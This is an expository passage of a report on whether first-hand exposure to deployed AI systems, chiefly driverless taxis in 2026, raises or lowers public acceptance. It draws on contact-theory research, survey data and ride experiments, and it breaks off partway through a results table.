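# Does direct exposure to deployed AI systems increase or reduce public acceptance?

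## What counts as exposure and what counts as acceptance

Companies and governments now deploy artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people encounter on the street, at work and on the phone. This direct exposure may increase public acceptance if people get used to a system and drop their objections, or reduce it if they see the system fail or take somebody's job. The question is which of these happens, and to whom.

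On 1 September 2026, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began offering public rides in Denver in cars with nobody at the wheel. The first rides went to selected people who had downloaded the company's app, and Waymo planned to add others on a rolling basis (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). Other people in Denver were also exposed to the cars, in a sense, when they drove beside them or met them at a pedestrian crossing.

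Suppose a pollster asked Denver residents about driverless cars in August 2026 and again a year later, and found that opinion had become more favorable. Contact theory, a claim from the study of prejudice that meeting members of another group can reduce hostility to it, would predict a change like this. But it matters which residents changed their minds and what they came to accept. A resident can come to enjoy the rides and still want the city to cap the fleet. The change may also have had nothing to do with the cars.

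### Driverless taxis in late 2026

A driverless taxi (or robotaxi) is a car for hire that drives itself with no human driver on board. Passengers call it with a phone app, and a computer steers it using cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The car works only inside an area the operator has chosen; Waymo's in Las Vegas covers 24 square miles. People still help the cars remotely. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) found from the state regulator's data that Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about four times for every hundred rides.

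Waymo is by far the largest American robotaxi operator. Governing's *Making Way for Robotaxis* (2026) put its fleet at 2,000 cars in five areas early in the year. By October it had 4,000 to 4,500 cars in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026). Those cars make more than 500,000 paid trips a week, according to *Robotaxi，光会“开车”还不够* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Hubbard's September figure for California is about 357,000 a week, so a large part of the country's robotaxi riding happens in one state.

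Las Vegas has the most crowded robotaxi market. Waymo opened there on 15 September, making it the company's fourth new American city that month (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*). Motional, a Hyundai company, began fully driverless service for Uber customers on 2 December (Broderick, 2026, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*). Zoox and Tesla compete for the same passengers.

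The market research firm Berg Insight counted 6,500 driverless taxis worldwide at the end of 2025, with services mostly in the United States, China and the Middle East (Malinga, 2026, *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn*). Waymo's growth alone has made that figure out of date. Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first service in September 2026, but *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a human in the car, ready to take over. The service is therefore not yet strictly driverless, though a Londoner who has used it might well tell a pollster that they have ridden in a driverless taxi.

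### Four routes of exposure

Direct exposure means first-hand contact with a working AI system, such as using it, sharing a street with it, or working beside it or against it. Hearing about the system in the news is indirect exposure, which reaches far more people.

So far, most people who have used a driverless taxi asked to. Nearly 150,000 people rode with Waymo in Dallas between February and August 2026, all from a list of people who had registered their interest, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). The company then opened the service to everyone. In Las Vegas, by contrast, a person who orders an ordinary Uber may get a Motional driverless car at no extra cost and can switch to a human driver, according to Modern Robotics' *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026). Passengers there can therefore include people who had never thought about using a driverless taxi.

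People who share the street with self-driving cars are exposed to them without choosing to be. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and Hubbard calculates that they had no rider aboard on 47.9% of those miles. The Waymo car a San Francisco cyclist encounters is therefore very often empty. Most of these encounters presumably pass without incident, but Waymo cars stalled in large numbers and jammed traffic during a power cut in San Francisco and again during Independence Day celebrations, according to Huxiu. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links such trouble to expansion, since more cars in more cities run into more situations that the company had not foreseen.

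Mike O'Shaughnessy, deputy director for operations at Phoenix Sky Harbor airport, encountered Waymo's self-driving cars through work and at first did not want them on the airport's roads. Waymo introduced them in stages from 2023, first with human drivers, then with a computer driving and a human aboard in case of trouble, and finally without the human backup. After hundreds of thousands of pick-ups and drop-offs, O'Shaughnessy told Governing, "I trust them more than I trust myself driving." This is one manager's view, quoted in a magazine article on the promise of the technology, so it is only an illustration. The cars also do not threaten O'Shaughnessy's job. A human Uber driver in Las Vegas, where the app now sends some of the same requests to Motional's self-driving cars, competes with them and may see them quite differently.

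A Waymo car in Phoenix once drove down a railway track with a passenger inside and a train approaching. The car got clear, the passenger was unharmed, and Waymo corrected the software. Very few people saw it happen. Governing's article attributes public perceptions of safety largely to news reports of such incidents. This is plausible, since only 5% of American adults have ever taken a driverless ride, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*.

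One person can be exposed in all of these ways in a single week, which makes it hard to sort people into groups. If a researcher asks only "Have you ridden in one?", a cyclist who passes forty of the cars a day is counted as unexposed.

### Five measures of acceptance

Acceptance covers several attitudes and behaviors, and researchers usually measure one at a time. Comfort is how a person feels, or expects to feel, in a self-driving car. Trust is the belief that the car will drive safely without human supervision. Willingness to use concerns behavior, which researchers can ask about or measure by counting rides. Support for legal permission is a view about what the state should allow for everyone, including people who will never ride in the cars. Demand for oversight is how much testing and reporting a person wants, and how much power they want the authorities to have to stop the cars.

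Dana is an invented respondent, a nurse in Denver who works nights. Before driverless cars arrive, Dana would not ride in one, has no view on whether they drive well, and sees no reason to ban them. A year later Dana rides home in one most mornings, because the bus service is poor at that hour, and no longer grips the door handle. Dana's willingness to ride has risen sharply, and comfort has increased too. Trust has barely changed, because Dana has been in a car that froze at a junction for ten minutes. Support for permitting the cars has fallen, because Dana's brother drives for Uber and now earns less. Dana, who had never thought about oversight, now wants the city to be able to order the cars off the road in an emergency.

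Exposure made Dana willing to ride but opposed to granting permission. A company that surveyed Dana about riding and a city council that asked about permission would therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about the effect of exposure on acceptance.

Demand for oversight is the hardest measure to score. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, is "quite optimistic" about driverless cars, according to Governing, but also wants outside bodies to test them because federal policy leaves manufacturers to certify their own. Recording that as hostility would be a mistake. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority has likewise drafted safety targets for operators to meet before they move from one permit to the next, and its director sees a role for the cars if they fit in with other traffic. Researchers have to read answers about oversight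 together with answers about whether the cars should be allowed, because someone who wants both oversight and permission accepts the cars on conditions, while someone who wants oversight because a ban is not on offer does not accept them.

Ride counts record what people did, which may differ from what they tell a pollster, but they are still a rough guide to opinion. Waymo's California rides averaged around 288,000 a week in July and August 2026, then jumped to 357,000 in September. Public trust surely did not rise that much in a month. Waymo had halted freeway driving for more than two months, and Hubbard thinks the pause coincided with the dip. Ride counts also don't distinguish new riders from existing ones who ride more, and they leave out everyone who doesn't ride.

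### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing people who have used an AI system with people who have not can make exposure seem to increase acceptance even when it has no effect, because people who already accept the system may be more likely to try it. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 70 of whom would be very comfortable in a driverless car before any arrive. Once the cars arrive, 20 of those 70 take a ride, as do 30 of the other 930. If the rides change nobody's mind, a poll will find that 20 of the 50 riders (40%) are very comfortable, compared with 50 of the 950 non-riders (about 5%).

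Pew Research Center found the same proportions among American riders and non-riders in February 2026. Riding may still have had an effect, because the percentages would be the same if the rides had persuaded most of those 20 people. A single survey cannot show which explanation is right. The first requires only that enthusiasts be about nine times as likely to ride as everyone else, which is plausible for a service that began with waiting lists.

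A selection effect is a difference between exposed and unexposed people that existed before the exposure, and it can change over time. Once Waymo let anyone in Dallas hail a car, less eager people could start riding, so average comfort among riders could fall even if no individual became less comfortable with the cars. Selection can also raise the average, because people who hate their first ride tend to stop riding, and a survey of regular riders will miss them.

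A related problem is reverse causation, in which opinion brings about exposure. It applies to places as well as people. Doug Ducey, then governor of Arizona, invited Waymo to work with legislators and trade associations on friendly rules, and Phoenix became the first city with the service, in 2020. New York State requires a human safety operator, according to Huxiu. If Phoenix residents turn out to like driverless cars more than New Yorkers do, some of that preference may have existed already and helped bring the cars there. A governor's views are not the same as the voters', but the two are probably related. Opinion can also affect how much exposure people report, because someone who fears the cars may notice and remember more of them than a neighbour who walked past just as many.

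Other events may also affect opinion during the period of exposure. In the year driverless taxis reach a city, fares may rise, bus service may be cut, or there may be a widely publicized crash in another state. The taxis change too, since operators update the software and extend the routes, so a resident's opinion in 2026 may be about a rather different service from the one in 2024.

### Study designs, from weakest to strongest

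Researchers have several ways of dealing with these problems. The table ranks five by how well each can isolate the effect of exposure.

| Design | How it works | What a researcher can learn |
|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | Question many people once and compare those who have met the system with those who have not | Whether exposure and opinion go together, but not which came first |
| Repeated survey | Put the same questions to the public at intervals, often to a new sample each time | Whether opinion moved after the system arrived, but not whether the system moved it |
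| Before-and-after test | Question the same people shortly before and shortly after a contact, such as a ride | How those individuals changed; anything else that happened in between could still be the reason |
| Difference-in-differences | Take the change in an exposed group and subtract the change in a similar unexposed group | The effect of exposure, if the two groups would otherwise have moved in step |
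| Random assignment | Let chance decide who meets the system | The effect of that exposure on the people who took part |

A before-and-after test avoids part of the selection problem, because each person serves as their own comparison. But people who have just had a free ride from a friendly research team may, out of politeness, give a more favorable answer than they would a month later.

Difference-in-differences is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose 30% of people in Denver are comfortable with driverless cars before the launch and 38% a year later, while in a similar city without the cars the share goes from 32% to 37%. Denver rose by 8 points and the other city by 5, so the estimated effect is

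(38 − 30) − (37 − 32) = 3 points.

This comparison removes the starting gap between the cities and any trend they share. It assumes that acceptance in Denver would also have risen by 5 points without the cars. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually check whether acceptance in the two cities moved together in earlier years. People in the comparison city also read news about the cars, so the 3 points measure what first-hand contact adds to indirect exposure. Suitable comparison cities are running out, because Waymo operates in 15 areas and is preparing to enter another dozen.

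Random assignment solves the selection problem. If a coin toss decides who rides, enthusiasts and sceptics fall into both groups in about equal numbers, so a later difference in opinion must come from the ride or from chance, and a large enough sample makes the effect of chance small. Some people may refuse the ride, however. If Uber in Las Vegas offered a driverless car to randomly chosen customers and half of them switched to a human driver, comparing those who rode with everyone else would bring back the selection problem, because enthusiasts would be more likely to accept. The sound comparison is between everyone who got the offer and everyone who did not, whatever they then chose.

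Random assignment is not the best design for every question, even though it is at the top of the table. An experimenter can give volunteers a twenty-minute ride, but would struggle to give a randomly chosen half of the country's cities two years of driverless traffic. Much of what people in Denver will come to think depends on this slower exposure, which they don't choose. Difference-in-differences is usually the best available design for studying it.

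Studies also use different answer scales, so researchers compare them by converting effects into standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary within a sample. If answers on a seven-point trust scale typically lie about 1.5 points from the average, a rise of 0.3 points is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average exposed person would then trust the system more than about 58% of unexposed people do, compared with 50% if exposure had no effect.

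## What contact theory predicts, and whether it applies to machines

Contact theory began as an account of prejudice between human groups. Early studies suggested that white Americans who shared housing or workplaces with Black Americans became less prejudiced, and the psychologist Gordon Allport generalized this into a hypothesis in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). On this view, prejudice comes partly from fear and ignorance, and people lose some of both when they get to know members of the other group. If the same holds for driverless taxis, residents who ride in them should view them more favorably than residents who only read about them.

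Allport expected contact to help only under certain conditions. Thomas Pettigrew, a student of his, later sorted these into four: equal status, common goals, cooperation and the support of authorities. A mixed football team meets all of them. The players have equal standing on the pitch, whatever their standing elsewhere. They want the same result and have to pass to each other to get it, and the league that put them together supports the arrangement. Two groups of strangers who wait on the same railway platform every morning have plenty of contact but meet hardly any of the conditions.

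Allport warned that casual contact could mean "the more contact the more trouble". In *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, Paluck, Green and Green (2019) contrast this warning with later psychologists' more optimistic view that Allport's conditions help but contact works without them. The disagreement matters for driverless cars because most people who encounter them do so casually, on the street.

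### A shrinking effect

*A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) is the main source of the optimistic view of contact. It pooled the results of 515 studies, with more than 250,000 participants in 38 countries. More contact was associated with less prejudice, but the average correlation was a modest −0.21, which means that contact accounts for about 4% of the variation in prejudice.

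However, only 5% of those studies assigned contact at random and 71% were surveys, so selection effects may explain part of the link. Paluck and colleagues therefore looked for experiments that assigned contact at random and measured attitudes at least a day after contact began, and they found 27. Contact reduced prejudice in 24 of them, by an average of 0.39 standard deviations.

However, the larger and more precise experiments found smaller effects, as would be expected from publication bias, in which small studies are more likely to be published if they find large effects. Paluck and colleagues extended this trend to a hypothetical experiment of unlimited size and estimated an effect of about zero, with a wide margin of error. Three of the experiments had analysis plans that the researchers fixed in advance, which leaves less room to select favorable results. Their average effect was 0.016,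 which is close to zero.

Three experiments are too few to settle the matter. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, used public registries, where researchers announce their studies before running them, to collect the results of 41 contact experiments with 39,623 participants. Lowe counted only the outcomes that researchers had named in advance as their main ones. The average effect of contact alone was 0.08 standard deviations, enough to raise the share giving a favorable answer from 50% to 54%. Contact combined with something else, such as job training, had an effect of 0.13 standard deviations.

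The most recent estimate is higher. Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, pooled 209 outcomes from 61 in-person experiments and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. Two corrections for selective reporting lowered it to 0.24 and 0.17, and the average for registered experiments alone was 0.15. That last figure is still nearly twice Lowe's, probably in part because Clochard included all of a paper's main outcomes, while Lowe included only those the researchers had registered in advance. An effect between 0.1 and 0.2 seems a fair reading of the two estimates. The average person who has had contact would then view the other group more favorably than 54 to 58% of people who have not.

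Neither Lowe nor Clochard found that meeting Allport's conditions reliably made contact work better. Fourteen of the in-person experiments that Lowe reviewed met all four conditions, and their average effect was slightly smaller than that of the rest. In one, the Norwegian army had recruits from the majority and from ethnic minorities share rooms during eight weeks of boot camp. They had the same rank and tasks, and an officer enforced the arrangement. The majority recruits came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but they were no more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. Clochard found smaller effects where the groups had more of a common goal, but those experiments differed in many other ways, and Lowe's own experiment suggests that common goals help. Lowe randomly assigned Indian men of different castes to be teammates or opponents in cricket matches.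 Playing together improved relations between the castes, and playing against each other seemed to harm them, though that estimate was imprecise.

Lowe also found that contact improves people's attitudes toward the individuals they meet by 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations more than their attitudes toward those individuals' group. Iraqi Christians whom a researcher had placed on football teams with Muslims were 49 percentage points more likely to be training with Muslims six months later, but no more likely to visit a restaurant in mainly Muslim Mosul. Similarly, a driverless taxi passenger might come to like the service without becoming any keener on a city full of driverless cars.

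### When contact goes badly

Most of these experiments arranged encounters that were meant to be pleasant, but everyday contact also includes insults and quarrels. In 2012 the psychologist Fiona Barlow and colleagues found that negative contact predicted higher prejudice more strongly than positive contact predicted lower prejudice, among both white Australians and white Americans.

Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues (2024), in *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact*, tested the idea on 238 samples with 152,985 participants. Negative contact correlated with higher prejudice at 0.37, and positive contact correlated with lower prejudice at 0.23. When they pooled all contact regardless of quality, the correlation was almost exactly zero. That last figure depends heavily on the mix of studies, because the team deliberately included negative contact where it could. In ordinary life people report far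 more good encounters than bad ones, so the total effect of the good ones may still be larger.

About 85% of the samples came from one-off surveys, so part of the 0.37 may be reverse causation, in which prejudice leads people to have bad encounters, or at least to remember them as bad.

Paolini and colleagues also looked at what happens when people can choose whether to have contact again. They built on a model by the organizational theorist Jerker Denrell, in which people repeat what they enjoyed and avoid what they did not. Suppose that 1,000 people each take a driverless taxi and that one ride in ten goes badly. The 100 people who have a bad first ride never ride again. The other 900 ride twenty times each and have about two bad rides, so their impression matches the true rate of 10%. The 100 who quit have a bad-ride rate of 100%, and they never take the further rides that would correct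 their impression. Across all 1,000 people, the average impression is that 19% of rides go wrong, even though nobody is irrational or especially sensitive to bad news.

The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. The researchers used eight measures of whether people in a study could opt in or out. On four of them, the gap between the effects of negative and positive contact was wider where people had a choice. For example, in studies that participants were free to decline, negative contact had an effect of 0.42 and positive contact 0.26, compared with 0.11 and 0.20 in studies they were not free to decline. But the measure closest to Denrell's idea, whether people could opt out of the contact, showed the opposite. Negative contact had its largest effect, 0.49, on people who could not avoid the other group, though that figure comes from only seven samples. If this result holds, it is bad news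 for driverless cars, because cyclists who dislike them, unlike passengers, cannot choose to avoid them.

### Getting used to it, or feeling crowded

Contact theory is about people who interact, whereas the mere exposure effect requires only that they see something repeatedly. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, unfamiliar characters and photographs of faces, some of them once and others many times. The more often people had seen an item, the more they tended to like it, with the biggest gains early on. Later meta-analyses confirmed the rise but found that it has a limit. The largest recent one, by Matthew Montoya and colleagues in 2017, found an inverted U, in which liking rises, levels off, and then falls as people tire of the item.

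This gives a plausible reason to expect residents to stop minding driverless cars, but it is hard to apply precisely. Laboratory studies usually count exposures in the tens, and a cyclist in San Francisco can encounter that many driverless cars in a morning. Either the effect is complete within days of a launch, or the laboratory findings do not carry over to streets. The effect also concerns neutral encounters, which do not include meeting a car that is blocking a junction.

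Threat theory holds that newcomers raise hostility where people think they will lose jobs, space or power to them, and that more newcomers mean more hostility. Ryan Enos, a political scientist at Harvard, tested this on commuters near Boston. MPR News' *Mass transit and the way we break racial, ethnic barriers* (2014) recounts how the researchers sent Mexican immigrants to wait on nine station platforms that regular riders used every day. The newcomers spoke Spanish and did nothing else of note. After three days the regular riders had become more hostile to immigration. The hostility eased over the following week, according to Harvard Magazine's *Unraveling “Racial Threat”*.

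The experiment exposed commuters to the Spanish speakers at random, so the early rise in hostility is among the clearest causal evidence in this literature. The riders never spoke to the newcomers, so it is also a fair test of Allport's warning about casual contact. The later easing is harder to interpret. EGAP's *Brief 12*, a summary for policymakers, concludes that attitudes mellow over time, but ten days is weak support for that claim. Hostility may have eased because of the mere exposure effect, or simply because the riders were no longer surprised. For driverless taxis, polls taken in the first and second weeks after a launch could point in opposite directions even if both were accurate.

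The effect of contact also depends on how many members of the other group people meet. Lowe describes youth camps in India where researchers varied how many Muslim and Hindu boys shared a team. Boys with more teammates of the other religion became 0.22 standard deviations less willing to play with a stranger of that religion, and the drop came from the Hindu majority. Public opinion may therefore respond quite differently to a thousand driverless cars in a city than to fifty.

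### Five minutes with a robot

A few researchers have tested contact theory on machines. In *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots*, Sarda Gou, Webb and Prescott (2021) recruited 40 pairs of friends, couples and relatives, most of them connected with a British university. In half the pairs, one person spent up to five minutes with Pepper, a talking robot about the height of a small child, which played a shop assistant and recommended shampoo. That person then recorded a video about the meeting, and the other person watched it. The remaining pairs had no contact with robots and served as a comparison group.

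The average attitude of people who met Pepper improved from 2.82 to 2.48 on a scale from 1 (most positive) to 5 (most negative). The average for their friends, who saw only the video, barely changed, from 2.75 to 2.74. Both groups improved on a reaction-time test, which measures how readily people link robots with pleasant or unpleasant words. In a second study, with 46 people and a smaller robot called Nao, a friend's video again changed reaction times but not stated opinions.

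Only 20 people met Pepper, and they gave their answers minutes later, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. The reaction-time results are weaker than they look, because scores improved from 0.41 to 0.25 among people who watched the robot video but also from 0.44 to 0.34 among people who watched a friend describe meeting another person. That second group was too small to rule out chance, but some of the improvement may come from taking the same test twice. The finding on stated opinions is stronger, because the comparison groups also answered that questionnaire twice and barely changed.

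A larger pair of experiments in Turkey had a less encouraging result. Bagci, Akay, Dogan and Kanero (2026), in *'Human-Robot (Fast) Friendship' as a Tool to Improve Attitudes Towards Robots and Beyond*, had people take turns asking and answering increasingly personal questions with a Pepper robot controlled by a hidden experimenter. Psychologists use this technique to make strangers friendly quickly. Among 103 students, those who talked with the robot felt warmer towards social robots afterwards than those who had never met it. The researchers then repeated the test with 148 members of the public and added a third group, who sat in the same room as the robot for a couple of minutes while filling in a form. People who had talked with the robot trusted robots more, but their overall attitude was not measurably better than that of the other groups. Sitting in the room with the robot had no measurable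 effect.

Bagci and colleagues still see an indirect benefit, because the conversation raised trust and sympathy, and people with more of these also had better attitudes. But the study randomly assigned only the conversation, not trust or sympathy, so their link to attitudes is a correlation. A couple of minutes in a room is also not a real test of the mere exposure effect, which needs repetition. The results show more clearly that trust in a machine can rise while general liking stays the same.

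In both projects, the machine had a face and a voice, and the researchers scripted the encounter to go well. A driverless taxi has no face, and its encounters with the public are unscripted and can go badly, as when it cuts off a cyclist. The Turkish team says that robots may be a more distant kind of outsider than any human group, and a car is even more distant than a robot.

### A passenger, a cyclist and a taxi driver

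Allport's conditions fit a passenger in a driverless taxi rather well. Passenger and car have a common goal, at least in the sense that the car is meant to reach the address the passenger entered. The state has licensed the service, which gives it institutional support. The passenger and car have unequal status, but the difference favors the passenger and so is unlikely to cause resentment. Cooperation is the weak point, since the passenger does little except sit there. The Norwegian recruits cooperated more, because they had to make their beds together.

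A cyclist and a self-driving car at a junction share the goal of avoiding a collision, but otherwise they compete for the same few metres of road. They cooperate to some extent, because each has to predict what the other will do, but the cyclist cannot make eye contact with a driver or be confident that the car will respond to a wave. Their status is very unequal, since the car weighs two tonnes and the cyclist is unprotected. Support from the authorities may even reduce acceptance if the cyclist thinks the city or state allowed the cars without consulting anyone.

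Contact theory's conditions are nearly reversed for human taxi drivers. They compete with the machine for the same fares, and in Las Vegas the Uber app, the closest thing drivers have to an authority at work, supports the competition. The most similar human case is Lowe's cricket opponents. Threat theory also applies, because it covers fears that don't come from ignorance. Riding in a self-driving taxi will not change a driver's expectation of earning less.

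A deeper problem with the analogy is that contact theorists treat hostility to a human group as a mistake that better acquaintance will correct, whereas hostility to a machine may be justified. If the driverless cars in a city drive badly, residents will learn this through contact, and the resulting fall in acceptance would reflect an accurate judgment. Warmer attitudes to immigrants after contact are a good outcome, but whether greater acceptance of a machine is good depends on how well the machine works.

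### One failure, one fleet

People in a group make their own mistakes, but the cars in a fleet run the same software, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them. By this argument, one car's failure should damage opinion of the fleet far more than one person's bad behavior damages opinion of their group.

The logic is sound as far as it goes, and it can be put in numbers. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 10% chance that the fleet's software has a hidden fault. With the fault, a car blocks a given junction on one wet night in 100, and without it on one in 10,000. The resident then sees a car blocking the junction in the rain. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the chance that the fault exists rises to

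(0.10 × 0.01) ÷ (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.92.

The resident should now expect trouble from every car in the fleet, and the risk from the next one looks about eight times as high as before. If the resident believes that 10% of the city's human taxi drivers are careless, with the same failure rates, and sees one of them block the junction, that driver is 92% likely to be careless. But the resident has learned almost nothing about the next driver, who is a different person.

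Good behavior is also evidence about the whole fleet, but each instance adds little. One trouble-free wet night lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 9.9%, and a hundred lower it to about 4%. When failures are rare, even an unbiased resident would therefore give one failure much more weight than one success. Part of the negativity that Paolini and colleagues measured between human groups may be bias, but some of it is what anyone should expect from rare events.

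In practice, one self-driving car's failure can be poor evidence about other cars. An operator can repair a fault in every car at once, as Waymo did after one of its cars drove along a railway track in Phoenix, so an old failure may not reflect the current fleet. This helps only if people hear about the repair and believe it. Some failures also have local causes, such as a dirty sensor or confusing roadworks. A Waymo failure is weak evidence about Zoox, which runs different software, though many residents will not know which company's car they saw.

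The comparison also assumes that people are fairer to one another than they are. Prejudice consists largely of treating one person's act as typical of a group, and Paolini and colleagues think that bad encounters make group membership stand out more. The gap between a fleet and a group is therefore probably smaller in how people actually generalize than in the arithmetic. The obvious test would be to vary whether participants believe that the machines share the same software, but none of the robot experiments did this.

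### What each theory predicts

The four ideas make the most similar predictions about passengers. Their predictions differ more for people on the street, whom repeated neutral encounters should reassure but a growing fleet should annoy, and for workers, where much depends on whether the machine helps with the job or takes it.

| Route of exposure | Contact theory | Negative contact | Mere exposure effect | Threat theory |
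|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riding in the car | Small rise in acceptance, mostly of the service itself | A bad first ride ends the riding, and the bad opinion stays | Comfort rises over the first rides, then levels off | Little change, unless the rider's own job is at risk |
| Sharing a street | No clear gain, and perhaps trouble, because few of the conditions hold | Bad encounters weigh more than good ones, and nobody can opt out | Objections fade if the cars cause no trouble | Hostility rises with the size of the fleet, though the first reaction may ease |
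| Working beside or against it | Rises where worker and machine share a goal, falls where they compete | Each failure that a worker has to clean up lowers trust | Some easing with routine | Hostility is greatest where pay or jobs are at stake |
| Hearing about it (indirect exposure) | Weaker than meeting it; a friend's account may help a little | Reports of failures outweigh reports of ordinary trips | The name grows familiar, but reports of trouble are not neutral | Hostility rises when the news is about lost jobs |

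## What riding in a driverless car does to opinion

Americans who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with the idea than those who have not. The Transportation Heartbeat of America, a national survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, found one of the widest gaps. Batur and Pendyala report in *America meets the self-driving car* that about 7% of adults had ridden in a driverless car. Nearly 72% of those riders said they would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of everyone else.

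Pew Research Center's gap, 40% against 5%, looks different mainly because Pew counted only people who would be "extremely" or "very" comfortable, while the Heartbeat researchers also counted those who would be "somewhat" comfortable. Among all 5,119 adults in Pew's sample, 7% would be extremely or very comfortable and another 16% somewhat comfortable. The total, 23%, is close to the Heartbeat figure of 24.7%. Most people in both surveys were wary, and 43% of Pew's sample said they would be not at all comfortable.

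### Who the riders are

Riders differ demographically from the country as a whole. In the Heartbeat survey, 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a driverless car, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. The rate was 10.2% among men and 4.1% among women. It was 18.1% among people with graduate degrees and 3.1% among those with some college education or a two-year degree. People in the richest households were nearly four times as likely to have ridden as those in the poorest.

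The same groups tend to be more comfortable with the cars in general. Young people, men and people with high incomes all reported more comfort, and people with graduate degrees were about three times as likely to feel comfortable as people who had not gone beyond high school. Some of the gap between riders and non-riders must therefore come from riders being more often young, well-educated men. Even among people of the same age, sex and education, those who are afraid of the cars are less likely to order one.

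Batur and Pendyala write that "nothing matters more than firsthand experience" for comfort. This is right as a description of who is comfortable, since no other characteristic separated people so sharply, but it does not establish that riding caused the comfort. Even among riders, more than a quarter did not say they would be comfortable riding alone.

### How far riders can move the average

Even without knowing how much of the gap riding caused, it is possible to work out the most that riding could have done to national opinion. Overall comfort is the average of riders and non-riders, weighted by how many there are of each:

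(0.07 × 72) + (0.93 × 21) ≈ 24.6%.

This is almost exactly the 24.7% that the survey reports. Now suppose that riding caused the entire gap, so that without it the riders would have been just like everyone else. Comfort would then have been 21% across the country, and riding would have added

0.07 × (72 − 21) ≈ 3.6 points.

The most that riding can add to average comfort is the share of people who have ridden multiplied by the gap between riders and non-riders. Pew's numbers give a ceiling of 0.05 × (40 − 5), or a little under 2 points. This assumes that riders were at least as comfortable as other people before they rode, which seems safe. It also leaves out any effect riders have on their friends, which may be small, judging from the Pepper robot experiment, in which people who watched a friend's video of the meeting barely changed their stated attitudes.

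In a city where 30% of adults had ridden, the same gap would mean that riding had raised comfort by at most 0.30 × 51, or about 15 points, from 21% to about 36%. A poll would almost certainly detect a change that large, but the true effect would probably be much smaller. If 50% of riders had been comfortable before their first ride, riding would have raised comfort among riders by 22 points, which comes to 1.5 points for the country and 6.6 points for the city. The gap would probably also be narrower in such a city, because many of its riders would not be early enthusiasts.

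Few places are likely to have ridership near 30%. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% of 1,280 residents had recently used a driverless ride service, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), which puts the ceiling there at about 2.6 points. *From Trial to Deployment* (Cai and Wang, 2026) reports that 60.1% of a sample of 336 people had ridden in Wuhan, China, where the technology company Baidu runs a large fleet. That figure should not be used in the formula, because the researchers handed out 600 of their 811 questionnaires at the taxis' pick-up and drop-off points. Drivers for ride-hailing apps, who saw the driverless taxis as competitors, were also less likely to respond, at about 20% compared with about 50% of other people.

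Riding in Wuhan is also a poor guide to trust because people may take a driverless taxi just because it is cheap. Baidu charged about a third of the normal taxi fare, and sensitivity to cost was one of the two strongest predictors of how often people chose a driverless taxi for the survey's hypothetical trips.

According to Broderick's *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (2026), Americans may have been warming to self-driving cars by October 2026. If national opinion has moved more than a few points since the winter, riding can't explain most of the change unless the number of riders has grown enormously.

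### Before and after a ride

Researchers can better measure the effect of riding by questioning the same people before and after. Wang, Hu and colleagues, in *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, did this in late 2023 with 30 people in Guangzhou, China, who had never been in a self-driving car. Each took a 40-minute ride of about 15 kilometers through city traffic in a taxi run by the Chinese company Pony.ai, with nobody in the driver's seat.

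Trust rose by 0.74 points on a scale from 1 to 7, though with so few people the true average rise could plausibly be between 0.34 and 1.13. The researchers also measured what they called willingness to pay, but two of its four questions asked only whether people were willing to use the service. This score rose by 0.69 among the 20 men and showed no clear change among the 10 women.

The effect would probably be smaller in ordinary life, for several reasons. The participants were aged 18 to 36, two experimenters rode with each of them, and Pony.ai helped with the study. The team acknowledges that no car failed on any of the rides, so the result applies only to rides that go well. The study also had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without riding.

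The wording of the trust questions may matter even more. Before the ride, people rated statements such as "I would feel safe in the autonomous vehicle." Afterwards, they rated "I felt safe in the autonomous vehicle." Four of the six questions changed in this way, from a prediction about such cars to a report on one trip. A passenger could feel safe on a smooth ride in daylight and still expect to feel unsafe in the rain, so part of the 0.74 may come from the new wording rather than a change of opinion.

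Li, Shi and Li (2024), in *Effect of riding experience on changing opinions toward connected and autonomous vehicle*, used a larger sample and asked people the same question before and after the ride, which was whether they agreed that the technology was safe. They analyzed the answers of 159 people who rode in a converted Lincoln sedan at a 2019 conference on automated vehicles in Florida. The course was about 200 meters long, with one portable traffic light and a U-turn, and a human sat in the driver's seat ready to take over.

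After the ride, 51 people (about a third) were more positive, 28 (more than one in six) were more negative, and 80 gave the same answer. The share who agreed or strongly agreed that the technology was safe rose from 64% to 75%. If rides were equally likely to improve or worsen opinions, a split as uneven as 51 to 28 would occur only about once in a hundred tries, so the average improvement is probably real.

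Where people started made a large difference:

| Opinion before the ride | People | Became more positive | Became more negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed or neutral | 57 | 35 | 4 |
| Agreed or strongly agreed | 102 | 16 | 24 |

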